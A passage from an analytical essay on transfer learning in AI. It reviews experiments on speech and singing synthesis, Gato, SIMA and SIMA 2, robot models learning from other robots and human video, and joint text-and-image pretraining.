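Answering the question that UniVoice leaves open requires a data ablation. Wu and colleagues' paper doesn't help, because the "joint training" in its title means training two parts of a singing system together, on singing alone. A better test comes from Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *Everyone-Can-Sing*, a system designed to synthesise singing in anyone's voice from a five-second recording of them talking. They added 585 hours of English speech by 2,456 speakers to 62 hours of singing by 50 singers.

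Listeners rated the results from 1 to 5. With the mixed data, average quality was 4.01 ± 0.08 and resemblance to the target voice was 3.80 ± 0.13. With singing alone, the ratings were 3.83 ± 0.21 and 3.46 ± 0.49. These 95% confidence intervals overlap, so the results suggest that adding speech helps but don't establish it. The experiment may also understate the value of speech, because the singing-only version still used a voice encoder trained on speech.

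Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) separated the effects more clearly with *Prompt-Singer*, a system that takes written requests about the singer's gender, vocal range and volume. They trained it on 127 hours of singing, with and without an additional 179 hours of speech. Adding speech improved the sound quality and made the system follow requests more accurately, but it made the melody slightly less accurate. When they cut the singing to as little as ten minutes and kept 100 hours of speech, they found that speech could not replace singing.

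VocalRender, which starts from the weights of a speech network, has the same weakness. When Chen and colleagues trained it on little singing, its word error rate barely rose, but its pitch accuracy fell by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is close to what one would expect if phonemes transfer from speech to singing but melody doesn't.

Older studies also support this, though their evidence is weaker. *VITS-based Singing Voice Conversion System with DSPGAN post-processing for SVCC2023* (2023) describes a system that changes one singer's voice into another's. Twenty listeners found its output less natural when the developers left out pre-training on speech. *Singing Synthesis* (2019) mentions that adding about 40 hours of speech by the same person seemed to improve the sound, but gives no measurements. *Karaoker* (2022) trained a singing synthesiser on speech recordings alone. Versions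 that stayed within the range of the speech data lacked expression, while several that went beyond it had unexpected side effects and got lower ratings from listeners.

### Whether singing helps speech

Fewer experiments test the reverse direction, from singing to speech. Bereuter and colleagues did so by giving noisy speech to the networks they had trained only on songs. A related decibel score rose from 6.0 for the unprocessed recordings to 11.8 with the band-split network and 13.0 with the diffusion model, compared with 17.4 and 15.1 for the versions trained on speech. The networks therefore learned a fair amount about cleaning up speech from thirty-five hours of songs. Songs did not clearly improve the networks that had already been trained on speech. After full fine-tuning on songs, the band-split network's score on speech fell to 16.2, and the diffusion model's hardly changed.

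Wei, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Distillation from Speech and Music Representation Models*, more directly tested the effect of adding music. They trained small networks to reproduce the internal representations of two larger ones, HuBERT for speech and MERT for music. Adding 1,000 hours of music to 960 hours of speech raised accuracy at identifying singers from 82.0% to 87.3%, but also raised the word error rate in speech recognition from 15.0% to 15.8%. The number of training steps stayed the same, so the networks trained on less speech when music was added. This may explain the small loss in speech recognition, rather than interference between speech and music.

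The two larger networks can be usefully compared because they trained on similar amounts of audio. HuBERT was nearly as good as MERT at identifying singers (81.5% against 85.7%), but MERT was much worse than HuBERT at identifying speakers (29.5% against 81.4%). One possible reason is that MERT trained on music with instruments, and much of what it learned may concern them. HuBERT was worse than MERT at naming the pitch of musical notes (70.0% against 91.3%). The asymmetry resembles the one Longpre and colleagues found between languages.

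### Collecting more singing instead

Developers who can get enough singing data have less need for speech data. *SoulX-Singer* (Qian, Meng and colleagues, 2026) is an example of coverage because it trained a singing synthesiser on more than 42,000 hours of vocals, almost 700 times as much singing as Everyone-Can-Sing had. About 20,000 hours are in Mandarin, 20,000 in English and 2,000 in Cantonese.

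Qian and colleagues annotated the songs automatically. They used one program to extract the lead vocal from each song and another to remove the reverberation. Speech recognisers then transcribed the lyrics, and another model identified the notes. The pipeline checked each transcript against reference lyrics and discarded samples with missing or extra words. The system therefore still benefits from speech technology, but through the tools that prepared its data. Preparing data on this scale would have been far more expensive without recognisers that work tolerably well on singing.

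Chen and colleagues compared SoulX-Singer with VocalRender, which started from the speech network's weights and was trained on only about 2,300 hours of singing. On newly released songs, VocalRender had a slightly lower word error rate (4.5% against 5.0%), and listeners in a separate comparison found it more natural. SoulX-Singer had higher pitch accuracy (0.70 against 0.63), and its timing was closer to the original. These results again fit the idea that a network can learn pronunciation from speech but has to learn melody from songs. They don't prove it, because the two systems have different designs, and SoulX-Singer also receives the duration of every note, while VocalRender has to infer the timing from the written score. The comparison also doesn't include a VocalRender trained from scratch.

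### Speech and song in people

Psychologists have long debated whether people process speech and music with shared or separate systems. Wisniewski, Mantell and Pfordresher (2013), in *Transfer Effects in the Vocal Imitation of Speech and Song*, approached the question by measuring transfer. Sixteen students each imitated a short recording eight times. Half the students practised speech and half practised song. They then imitated a new recording four times. It could differ from the first in its words, in whether it was spoken or sung, and in whether its pitch followed the pattern of a statement or a question.

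Changing the words had no effect on how accurately the students matched the pitch. They did better when the new recording kept both the pitch pattern and the mode (speech or song), or changed both, than when it changed only one. Wisniewski and colleagues conclude that the brain neither handles pitch identically in speech and song nor uses two independent systems. If it handled pitch identically, practising a spoken question should have prepared students well for singing a melody of the same shape. If the systems were independent, the shape should not have mattered when students switched between speech and song.

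The comparison with neural networks is loose. The students had been talking for around twenty years, so the experiment measured how a few minutes' practice affected skills they already had, whereas the networks began with little or no singing ability. Sixteen people is also a small sample for such a complicated pattern.

Wisniewski and colleagues also discuss a finding that may be more relevant. Speakers of tone languages such as Mandarin, in which pitch distinguishes words, imitate sung melodies more accurately on average than English speakers do. This could be long-term transfer from speech to singing, in the same skill that the networks failed to learn from speech data. The advantage could also be cultural, since a later study of musical pitch perception found one in speakers of Mandarin but not in speakers of Hmong, which is also a tone language. Researchers could test for transfer much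 more cleanly in networks than in people, by pre-training one network on Mandarin and another on the same amount of English, then comparing how well each learns to sing.

### How much this says about generality

Singing is very similar to speech, so transfer between them is weak evidence for general intelligence. Failure would have been more informative, because if networks couldn't reuse phonemes when a singer stretched the vowels, there would be little reason to expect transfer between tasks that share much less, such as language and vision. None of these experiments tested whether learning about voices helps with tasks that don't involve sound.

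The case shows that reuse can greatly reduce the number of examples a new task requires, but people had to set up that reuse. Researchers chose speech as the source because they already knew it was related to singing, and Zheng and colleagues gave melody its own channel because they could see where speech and singing would conflict. A more general system would have to notice such relationships itself. People also find this hard, as the experiments with the Tower of Hanoi and the monsters showed.

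SoulX-Singer relied on a vast stock of recorded songs, with published lyrics to check the transcripts against. Much ordinary work leaves no comparable record, so SoulX-Singer does not show that coverage can replace transfer everywhere.

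## Gato and later agents for games and robots

Agents, the networks that choose actions in a game or for a robot, allow tests of transfer between tasks that differ more than speech and singing do. Two games may have almost nothing in common, and a robot can learn from other robots, web pages or videos of people. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, made a well-known early attempt to train one network on tasks this varied. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) describes the resulting network, Gato, which could play Atari games, caption photographs, hold a simple conversation and stack blocks with a real robot arm, all with the same set of weights.

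### One stream of tokens

Language models represent each token of text as a number. Reed and colleagues turned actions and sensor readings into numbered tokens as well, so that Gato could train almost as a language model does. Text used the numbers from 0 to 31,999. Button presses were already whole numbers, all below 1,024. Joint torques, the turning forces at a robot's joints, vary continuously between −1 and 1, so they divided that range into 1,024 equal bins and numbered the bins from 32,000 upwards. A torque of zero became token 32,512.

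Sensor readings, such as joint angles and speeds, can be much larger. The researchers compressed them before sorting them into the same bins:

compressed reading = sign(x) × log(100|x| + 1) ÷ log(25,601)

A reading of 1 becomes 0.45 and a reading of 10 becomes 0.68, which leaves plenty of bins for small differences near zero. The researchers cut each image into squares of 16 by 16 pixels. Instead of giving each square a token number, they used a small network to convert it into a list of numbers that took a token's place in the sequence.

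The sequence followed the order of events, with an observation, a separator, the action taken, then the next observation. Gato learned to predict each token from the ones before it, and the training program minimised this error:

loss = −Σ m × log(probability of the correct token)

Here m is 1 for text and actions and 0 for images and sensor readings, so Gato was trained to predict only text and actions. To play a game, it took in the current frame and output the tokens for an action, which the game then carried out. A recorded demonstration at the start of the sequence indicated which task to perform.

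Most of the actions Gato imitated came from specialist networks that had learned their tasks by reinforcement learning. Each Atari specialist had played for 200 million steps. The training data covered 596 control tasks, which supplied 85% of the samples, and eight collections of text and images, for a total of 604. The training was less varied than one might assume from the total, because 254 of the tasks came from DM Lab, a simulator of 3D mazes and puzzles, and another 110 were variants of the DM Control Suite, in which simple simulated bodies learn to move.

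### Gato against specialists

Gato reached at least half of the expert's score on more than 450 tasks. It averaged 93% of the expert's score on BabyAI, a set of grid puzzles with written instructions, and 91% in DM Lab, but only 31% on the main set of Atari games.

Reed and colleagues trained a network of the same design and size as Gato, with about 1.2 billion weights, on those 51 Atari games alone to see how much better a specialist could do. It beat the average human player at 44 of the games, compared with 23 for Gato. Sharing a network with hundreds of other tasks may have hurt Gato, but the comparison can't establish this because the specialist probably practised the games far more. Less than a tenth of Gato's training samples came from them. Reed and colleagues suspected that Gato's limited capacity caused the gap and expected a bigger network to close it. They had trained versions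 of Gato with 79 million, 364 million and 1.2 billion weights, and the larger ones always did better after the same amount of training.

Gato was competitive with specialized systems on other tasks. It scored 75% on the hardest BabyAI level, while two earlier systems trained only on that level scored 77% and 90%. Those systems had a million demonstrations of the level and Gato had 100,000, so training on the other levels may have made up for some of the missing data. In stacking blocks of unfamiliar shapes with a real robot arm, Gato succeeded 50.2% of the time and a system built only for stacking succeeded 49% of the time, so training on hundreds of other tasks had no clear effect on Gato's stacking.

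### Four held-out tasks

Reed and colleagues tested transfer more directly on four tasks they had kept out of training: swinging a pole upright on a moving cart, completing an assembly task with a simulated robot arm, collecting green apples before a gold one in DM Lab, and playing the Atari game Boxing.

To save computing time, the researchers used the version with 364 million weights. They pre-trained one copy on all the data, another only on data from the same domain as the held-out task, and a third on text and images with no control data. A fourth started from random weights. They then trained each network on between one and 1,000 demonstrations of the held-out task. Reed and colleagues published the scores as curves with almost no numerical values, so the table only ranks the networks.

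| Held-out task | All data | Same domain only | Text and images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | Best | Second | No better than from scratch |
| Robot-arm assembly | Best, by a smaller margin | Second | Worse than from scratch |
| Collecting apples | No better than same domain only | Close to the maximum score of 19 | Better than from scratch |
| Atari Boxing | Worse than from scratch | Worse than from scratch | Worse than from scratch |

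Related data clearly helped on the first three tasks. Text and images helped only with the apples, the one task of the three in which the agent sees pictures. Reed and colleagues thought skills from captioning might have carried over. If so, those skills were probably perceptual. The cart and pole result is more interesting because adding data from other domains helped more than using the same domain alone. Text and images alone didn't help with this task, so the benefit most likely came from data on other simulated bodies and robot arms, although Reed and colleagues didn't test the effect of those data separately.

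Even pre-training on dozens of other Atari games made the network worse at Boxing. Reed and colleagues attributed this to the game's appearance, which is unlike anything else in the training data. That could explain why pre-training didn't help, but not why it made the network worse. One possible cause is ossification, which Hernandez and colleagues suspected when their pre-trained models adapted poorly to Python.

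The fine-tuning settings make the harm from pre-training on Boxing more surprising. Every network, including the one with random initial weights, trained on the demonstrations at a learning rate of 0.00001, a twentieth of the peak rate in pre-training. As in the wav2vec 2.0 experiment on singing, such a low rate probably puts a randomly initialised network at a disadvantage, so the gains from pre-training on the other tasks may be exaggerated. The researchers also recorded each network's best average score during fine-tuning instead of its final one, which overstates the performance of a network whose scores fluctuate.

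In the robot arm experiments, Gato matched the expert that had produced its demonstrations after seeing only 10 with the unfamiliar blocks, and it did better than the expert after 100 or 1,000. Reed and colleagues then asked it to stack a blue block on a green one, when it had only ever seen the arm stack red on blue. After fine-tuning on 500 demonstrations, which took under three hours to record, Gato succeeded 60% of the time. A baseline trained from scratch succeeded once in 200 attempts. Gato also had some simulated demonstrations of the new goal, which the baseline apparently lacked, but they are unlikely to explain a gap this large. This is strong positive transfer, but it is also very near transfer, since the arm, the table and the movements were all familiar.

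Further data ablations, on simulated stacking, provide evidence against the value of broad pre-training. The network pre-trained only on stacking did best overall, ahead of the one pre-trained on the full data mixture. A network pre-trained only on the DM Control Suite also beat the full-mixture network, both before fine-tuning and after extensive fine-tuning. Reed and colleagues inferred that Gato might not be using what it had learned from text when it adapted to robot tasks.

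### Separate skills or too small a network

*Gato's Generalisation* suggests that Gato mostly stored its skills separately. Each kind of task produces tokens that are easy to recognise, since Atari frames look nothing like lists of joint angles. Early layers could therefore identify the kind of task, and later layers could route it to its own memorised behaviour. Related tasks would share good representations of their inputs, and perhaps benefit from weights already trained on other tasks, but they would not share a general ability to plan. The essay concludes that Gato was no more general than the collection of experts it had imitated. It also notes that DeepMind's earlier Atari networks needed only about a million weights per game. The author calls the routing idea speculative and admits to playing devil's advocate.

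Reed and colleagues recorded Gato's internal activity halfway through its layers on 11 tasks and plotted it in two dimensions. Each task formed its own cluster, which fits separate storage of skills. But clusters from the same domain lay close together, and the held-out cart and pole task landed beside another task from the DM Control Suite. Neither observation settles whether Gato stores skills separately or reuses them, because a network that reused skills would still need to represent which game it was playing. An ablation would be more informative. If disabling the parts most important to one game left performance on all the others intact, the case for separate storage would be much stronger.

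Defenders of the approach can reply that nobody should have expected far transfer from Gato. DeepMind had limited its size so that it could control a robot arm 20 times a second. PaLM, a language model from the same year, had 540 billion weights, more than 450 times as many as Gato. The held-out tests used an even smaller version of Gato. Gato could also take in only 1,024 tokens at once, which often covered just a few moments of a game. In early trials, a demonstration in the prompt did not noticeably help it with new environments. Atari was also a hard test of transfer, because DeepMind researchers had found in 2016 that its games differ too much in appearance, controls and strategy for skills to carry over easily.

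This defence is a reasonable explanation of the failure, but it isn't evidence of transfer. If it is correct, transfer should become easier to find as networks grow and their training tasks become more varied and more closely connected. Experiments with later agents have tested parts of this prediction.

### SIMA and unfamiliar games

Google DeepMind next trained an agent on games that have more in common. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (SIMA Team, 2024) describes SIMA, which follows short written instructions such as "collect carbon" in 3D games and research simulators. It learned by imitating people, and like them it sees the screen and uses a keyboard and mouse. This shared interface makes skills easier to transfer between games, since the left mouse button picks things up in most of them.

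The SIMA Team compared SIMA with seven specialists, each trained to act in only one environment. SIMA did 67% better on average, and its advantage was statistically significant in all seven environments. The comparison was demanding for SIMA because all the agents trained for 1.2 million steps, and SIMA had to divide its steps among many environments. Some specialists may have overfitted by repeating a small dataset too many times. The team guarded against this only for Goat Simulator 3, by keeping that specialist's best version. Even so, joint training had a clearly better result here than it did for Gato on Atari.

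The team then removed one environment at a time from the training data and tested the agent there. These agents could still walk down a hill or pick up an object of a named colour, but they lacked skills specific to the held-out game. Goat Simulator 3 is the clearest case, because even SIMA's pre-trained image-processing parts had not been tuned on it. The agent that had never practised the game did about as well as the specialist. The specialist was better at the game's peculiar interactions, while the unpractised agent was better at things common to many games. Better vision alone can't explain the unpractised agent's performance, since it also had to know which keys to press.

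SIMA also used image networks pre-trained on general images and video. When the team replaced them with one trained from scratch, performance fell substantially overall, but in three of the seven environments the drop was too small to distinguish from chance. The team did not vary the number of training games, so the experiments don't show whether more games would have improved transfer.

### SIMA 2

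SIMA's successor starts from Gemini, Google's family of models for text, images and other media. In *SIMA 2*, the SIMA Team (2025) fine-tuned a small version called Flash-Lite on recorded play from ten games and simulators, mixed with some data of the kind Gemini was originally trained on. The team then trained the model with reinforcement learning in the same environments.

The main tests on unseen games used ASKA, a Viking survival game first released in 2024, and 50 kinds of task in Minecraft. The first SIMA succeeded at only two of the Minecraft tasks, digging up dirt and fighting a spider. SIMA 2 succeeded at 26 in at least some attempts. Minecraft is a lenient test because Gemini's training data surely included many of the online guides to it. ASKA is newer and less documented, and SIMA 2's success rate there was also more than 10 percentage points above the first SIMA's.

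Neither training on games nor training on the web would have been enough by itself. Without the gameplay data, Flash-Lite succeeded at 3.2% of tasks in the ten training environments, and the larger Gemini Pro at 7.0%, despite considerable work on the prompts. A model can know what a campfire is without knowing how to steer towards one. The first SIMA had the opposite problem and often failed to recognise a campfire that looked different in a new game. SIMA 2 can also follow instructions in French, German or Mandarin although all its gameplay data was in English, so it can use language skills from Gemini to direct the actions it learned later. It is harder to tell how much of its lead over SIMA comes from Gemini's pre-training, because the two agents also differ in size, design and training method, and the team did not train a SIMA 2 from scratch.

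Fine-tuning on games damaged some of Gemini's other abilities. After all the training, it scored 8.4% lower than the original model on a programming benchmark, 15.4% lower on competition mathematics and 19.5% lower on difficult science questions. The SIMA Team calls these reductions modest, and they are small compared with the near-total loss of conversational ability that other researchers have seen when fine-tuning a model only on actions. They are still negative transfer, even though the developers kept some of Gemini's old data in the training mixture to prevent it.

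The team also asked people who knew video games, but not Minecraft or ASKA, to attempt some of the same tasks. On their first tries, these people succeeded about 19% of the time on 16 Minecraft tasks and 32% of the time on 25 ASKA tasks. The team believes SIMA 2 is approaching this level. People tended to fail because they ran out of time, while the agent tended to fail because it explored badly. The team had to measure first attempts because people stopped being beginners after two or three tasks.

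SIMA 2 can improve in a new game, but only through more training. In ASKA, one copy of Gemini scored recordings of the agent's attempts from 0 to 100, and the agent trained on the scored attempts. After several rounds, its average score on a fixed set of tasks passed 50, the threshold for success. Another copy of Gemini could propose new tasks. Developers can use this method to cover more tasks without paying people for demonstrations. The method still relies on transfer, since the agent needs enough skill to make a first attempt worth learning from, and Gemini has to score attempts in a game it wasn't trained to judge.

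### Borrowing data from other robots

Transfer would be especially useful in robotics because a person normally has to operate a physical machine for every demonstration. The Open X-Embodiment collaboration was early to propose that laboratories pool recordings from different robots and train one network on all of them. Many robot developers now start with a network pre-trained on images and text, then train it to output movements. The result is called a vision-language-action model.

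Physical Intelligence, a robotics company in San Francisco, built a model meant to tidy homes it had never seen. The target was a mobile robot with arms, but the training data also came from stationary robots in many homes, various robots doing different tasks in laboratories, and the web. *π0.5* (2025) includes ablations that remove these additional sources separately.

Removing either set of recordings from other robots made the model significantly worse, on familiar and unfamiliar objects alike. One set added new surroundings and the other added new tasks. Removing the web data hurt performance mainly when instructions referred to unfamiliar kinds of object. *π0.5* offers the plausible explanation that a robot can learn how to grasp from other robots but needs web data to learn the names of objects such as colanders. Text and images did little for Gato's control tasks outside DM Lab, but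 here they helped the robot recognise the objects named in its instructions.

### From human video to robots

Videos of people at work are far easier to collect than robot recordings, but human hands look and move differently from robot grippers. Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested whether π0.5 could still learn from such videos. People did household tasks while wearing cameras on their heads and, in some recordings, also on their wrists. Software tracked their hands in three dimensions, and the researchers trained the model on the hand movements as if they came from another robot. They collected only 14 hours of video across four tasks.

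Each task included something that appeared in the human video but not in the robot data. For example, the robots had practised putting eggs into cartons, but only the people sorted them by colour. The table compares models fine-tuned with and without the human video.

| Task | New element in the human video | Robot data only | With human video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack | An unfamiliar kitchen | 32% | 71% |
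| Tidying a dresser | An unfamiliar home | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | New objects, such as kitchen tools | 53% | 63% |
| Packing eggs | Sorting by colour | 57% | 78% |

The 57% for eggs is close to what a robot would get by choosing cartons at random, so the sorting rule must have come from the people in the video. Some of the movement skill must also have come from the video, because the table-clearing and egg tasks used no separate planning step. In the two tidying tasks, using the video for both planning and movement worked better than using it for either alone.

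Kareer and colleagues repeated the experiment with models whose earlier robot training had covered 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the available combinations of scenes and tasks. Human video did not help at 0% or 25%. On the dresser task, it did not help at 50% either, and may have hurt. It clearly helped at 75% and 100%, and helped more when the researchers added data from other kinds of robot. On the egg task, more varied robot training barely improved the model trained without human video, but the model trained with it kept improving. Variety in the robot data was therefore useful mostly because it made the model better at learning from human video.

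When the model had little robot training, its internal activity formed separate clusters for human and robot recordings, much as Gato's did for different tasks. As the training became more varied, the clusters began to overlap, and models with more overlap also transferred more. The overlap may explain the better transfer, though both could result from better training in general.

This is some of the best evidence that transfer can grow with the variety of earlier training, but the amount of training data probably grew too, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Human video was nearly as good as recordings from the target robot for the egg and dresser tasks, but clearly worse for clearing the table, where it helped about as much as 400 demonstrations on a different robot arm.

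In *EgoStudy*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) kept the robot data fixed at about 350 hours and increased the human video from 1% to 100% of a collection of roughly 1,850 hours. They tested two designs, one built on a model of images and language and the other on a model that generates video. All versions trained for the same number of steps with the same expected amount of robot data, so extra training on robot data can't explain the results.

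With all of the video, errors in predicting where the robot's wrist would move in recordings from a real two-handed robot were 20% lower for the language-based design and 19% lower for the video-based one. In a simulated kitchen, errors were 15% and 10% lower. After further training on the kitchen tasks, success rates were also higher with all of the video, at 43.8% compared with 38.3% for the language-based design and 45.4% compared with 39.6% for the video-based one. Each rate comes from 240 attempts, so each difference amounts to 13 or 14 extra successes and could be due to chance. Even if both differences are real, a hundredfold increase in human video produced only a modest improvement.

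*EgoStudy* also compares video from several sources with a similar amount from EgoDex, a single public dataset. Errors were 2.8 to 5.7 times as high with EgoDex alone, which suggests that variety helps, but the gap is suspiciously large. Cutting the mixed video to a hundredth had changed the errors by a quarter at most, so eighteen hours of mixed video would have to be far more useful than 600 hours of EgoDex. Yuan and colleagues first say the EgoDex models were also trained on robot data, but later attribute part of the gap to a difference in robot data. If those models had little or no robot data, that alone could account for most of the gap.

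Their clearest finding is that more human video steadily improved predictions of where the wrist would go, but not of how it would turn or what the fingers would do. Yuan and colleagues suspect this is because software tracks fine hand movements less accurately and a robot's hand is built differently from a person's. Kareer and colleagues had used only robot data to learn the opening and closing of the gripper. As with melody in singing, developers still have to collect examples of the target for the part of the task that differs most from the source.

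## Language and images in one network

Many robot developers start from networks pre-trained on images and text, and these networks are a larger test of transfer between modalities. Pictures and text describe many of the same things, and developers have billions of examples of both. The results so far depend heavily on when a network is trained on each modality. Training on text and images together usually makes a network better at vision than training on the same images alone. But when researchers teach an already trained network something new in one modality, often only part of it carries over to the other, and sometimes almost nothing does.

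### Taking in and producing images

Much like Gato, these networks split pictures into small squares and convert the squares into lists of numbers, which go in the same sequence as the words. Attention layers can then carry information between squares and words. Researchers call captioning pictures and answering questions about them visual understanding. A network that does only this needs nothing more, because its output is ordinary text.

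Producing pictures takes a further method, because pictures do not come in tokens. Some developers first train a separate network to compress pictures into codes from a fixed list, called a codebook. The main network then predicts the codes one after another, as if they were words, and a decoder turns them back into pixels. Other developers train the main network to remove noise. In *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), researchers at Meta and the University of Oxford mostly use a version called flow matching, in which the training program blends each picture with random noise:

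noisy picture = t × picture + (1 − t) × noise

The program blends each training picture with noise in a proportion t, picked at random between 0 and 1, and the network learns to estimate the original picture from the blend. To draw something new, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in 25 steps, usually guided by a written prompt. The network trains on text and images in a single run, minimizing the text error plus three times the image error.

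### Adding language to a fixed amount of vision

The Meta and Oxford researchers trained a series of small networks on 50 billion tokens of image data and between 0 and 200 billion tokens of web text, then briefly trained each one to answer questions about pictures. The networks with more text did better on all four groups of visual benchmarks, with the largest relative gains on science questions with diagrams and on reading charts and documents. Better reading explains some of this improvement, since it helps a network understand the questions. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because text also lowered the error in image generation, even when the network generated images without a prompt.

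Transfer in the other direction was much weaker. Adding up to 200 billion tokens of visual understanding data to a fixed amount of text made the networks slightly worse at language. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* attributes this to the unusual style of captions. The visual understanding data clearly improved image generation, but image generation data had no consistent effect on either language or visual understanding.

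In most of these experiments, the pictures first passed through SigLIP 2, a vision network already trained on captioned pictures, so the system as a whole was not trained from scratch. The researchers found the same pattern when they removed SigLIP 2 and fed the network raw pixels instead.

Adding 200 billion tokens of text to 50 billion of images also means five times as much training in total. Testing whether text helps more than additional images requires holding that total fixed. The researchers did this in a separate search for the best mixture, training each network on a trillion tokens. The table shows some of the results. Prompt-following is the score on GenEval, which checks whether a generated picture contains the objects, colours and positions in the prompt.

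| Language / understanding / generation | Text accuracy | Visual questions | Prompt-following | Image error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% / 45% / 45% | 41.9 | 32.7 | 0.148 | 0.298 |
| 30% / 35% / 35% | 45.0 | 35.0 | 0.183 | 0.283 |
| 50% / 25% / 25% | 46.6 | 37.0 | 0.219 | 0.280 |
| 70% / 15% / 15% | 47.0 | 38.1 | 0.219 | 0.300 |
| 90% / 5% / 5% | 48.1 | 35.8 | 0.204 | 0.289 |
| 70% / 25% / 5% | 46.9 | 38.5 | 0.237 | 0.287 |

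The networks in the fourth row trained on a third as much image data as those in the first, yet scored 5.4 points higher on visual questions. The total amount of training was the same, so extra training cannot explain the gain. Text therefore helped visual understanding even in this stricter comparison, where it replaced images instead of adding to them. The image error shows no steady trend, so the evidence that text helps image generation is weaker here than in the first experiment.

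Two features of the search favour text, or at least make the result less certain. All the pictures came from a single collection of about 350 million, or roughly 90 billion tokens at 256 tokens a picture, so the mixtures richest in images must have repeated each picture several times, while text-rich mixtures replaced those repeats with new text. The scores are also noisy, since each mixture had only one training run, and raising the share of language from 20% to 30% lowered the visual score by about a point before it rose again.

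The mixture in the last row gave the best visual scores overall, and this result held in a larger test with 13.5 billion weights and two trillion tokens. The larger network scored 43.1 on visual questions with this mixture, compared with 41.4 with the 50/25/25 mixture. It also followed prompts slightly better, despite a fifth as much training on generation, but its image error was a little higher, at 0.272 compared with 0.261.

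### What the text contributes

One explanation for these gains is that text teaches a network how the world is arranged, which helps it interpret and generate images. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* favours this explanation and connects it with the hypothesis that models of different modalities converge on shared representations. Another of its experiments fits poorly with this explanation. The researchers trained networks on 50 billion tokens of natural images together with 50 billion tokens of one of three kinds of text: ordinary web pages, random strings of letters, or "words" made of one letter repeated a few times. All three lowered the image error, but the repeated letters, which carry no information about the world, lowered it most.

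The reverse experiment gave a similar result. Pairing text with pictures of a single flat colour lowered the network's perplexity on text by 0.211, while pairing it with natural photographs raised perplexity by 0.075. Perplexity measures prediction error and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the network is in effect choosing between, so lower is better. The researchers conclude that a demanding partner task competes for the network's capacity, while an easy one leaves room for some general benefit of training on two modalities. They checked that this benefit did not come merely from passing more data through the network. The benefit resembles the effect of general warm-up in other pre-training experiments, and part of the apparent transfer from language to vision may be of this kind.

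Even this benefit depended on the design of the network. In the researchers' standard design, text and images share the attention layers but have separate MLP layers. When the two modalities shared everything, text perplexity was 0.272 worse than with text alone, even though the only pictures were flat colours. Image error also rose. The fully shared network had fewer weights, so a lack of capacity probably contributed. When the researchers separated the attention layers as well as the MLP layers, the improvement in perplexity shrank from 0.211 to 0.045, and when they separated everything it disappeared. As with melody in UniVoice, the developers got positive transfer only after deciding which parts the two tasks should share.

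### Adding images to a fixed amount of text

In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models on 250 billion tokens of text and up to 75 billion tokens of captioned pictures and illustrated documents. The models could take in images but produced only text. Each was a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its weights for each token. The number of weights used per token ranged from 71 million to 3 billion across the models.

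Training on images had little overall effect on language performance. The largest model averaged 44.8% on 16 text benchmarks without images and 46.0% with the full 75 billion image tokens, while several smaller models did slightly worse with images. The clearest improvement was on two parts of the SpatialEval benchmark, in which the model answers questions about a maze or a map described only in words. Because these tests include no pictures, Wu and colleagues interpret the improvement as spatial knowledge transferring from vision to language.

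| Active weights | Text only | Text and images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71 million | 28.24% | 27.94% | −0.30 |
| 128 million | 27.89% | 30.17% | +2.28 |
| 340 million | 26.40% | 32.39% | +5.99 |
| 590 million | 29.87% | 38.93% | +9.06 |
| 874 million | 32.65% | 33.07% | +0.42 |
| 3 billion | 35.95% | 41.43% | +5.48 |

The advantage is larger in most of the bigger models than in the two smallest, but it nearly disappears at 874 million parameters and is smaller at 3 billion than at 590 million. These scores are consistent with a benefit that appears only once a model reaches a certain size. Wu and colleagues say the advantage widens substantially as models grow, but the scores don't show that it keeps growing beyond that size.

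By the end, the 3-billion-parameter model with images had also trained on 30% more tokens than its text-only counterpart. Wu and colleagues published scores after every 25 billion tokens, so the two models can be compared at equal totals. After 250 billion tokens, the mixed model scored 41.91% and the text-only model 35.95%, even though only about 192 billion of the mixed model's tokens were text. The gap is not decisive, because the text-only model had scored 40.28% one checkpoint earlier, and its score moved by more than four points between neighbouring checkpoints four times.

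Averaging several checkpoints gives a steadier comparison. Over the last four checkpoints up to 250 billion tokens, the mixed model leads 39.0% to 38.1%, and over all ten it leads by two points. When both models have seen roughly the same amount of text, the lead is about four points. Extra training therefore probably accounts for much of the reported gain, but some advantage seems to remain. That advantage still matters because the mixed model achieved it with 23% less text.

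However, the benefit may come from the added text rather than the pictures. Training scored the models only on their text predictions, and the added data included captions and documents that presumably often mention where things are. A model could learn about left and right from those words alone. Training another model on the same captions and documents without the pictures would test this.

Wu and colleagues also estimated how much extra computing a mixed model needs to predict text as well as a text-only one. If r is the number of multimodal tokens per text token, and g is the computing spent on text relative to the text-only model, then:

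total computing relative to text only = (1 + r) × g

Their fitted values of g were 0.952, 0.915 and 0.899 for r = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. At the highest ratio, the mixed model needed about 10% less computing on text but 16.9% more in total, so by this measure developers who care only about text should leave the images out. Longpre and colleagues' scores for pairs of languages often show the same pattern, in which adding a second language reduces the target-language data needed but not the total training.

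### Text that doesn't match the pictures

Captions make it hard to tell whether a network has transferred knowledge between modalities or just learned which words accompany which pictures. In *Better Together*, Gupta, Sundaram and colleagues (2025) passed images and text through the same layers in turn, without pairing sentences with pictures.

Their argument for why this should work treats each modality as a partial measurement of the same underlying facts:

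image data = A × shared facts + B × facts only images reveal + noise

text data = C × shared facts + D × facts only text reveals + noise

If the noise in the pictures is independent of the noise in the text, the information they carry about the shared facts adds up. Unpaired text can therefore reduce uncertainty about what is in the pictures, and it can help more than additional pictures if it covers something the pictures never show. For example, a sentence may give the colour of a mushroom's flesh, which photographs of its cap don't reveal. The proof assumes that the relationships are linear and that the analyst knows A, B, C and D, neither of which holds for a real network.

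The method improved image classification, but the gains shrank as labelled pictures became plentiful. With one labelled picture per category, adding text raised average accuracy on nine benchmarks from 45.5% to 51.4%. With four per category, the gain was 2.7 points. When the whole network was fine-tuned on all the pictures, adding text raised accuracy by 2.5 points, from 81.5% to 84.0%, mostly because the network became much better at telling apart models of car and aircraft.

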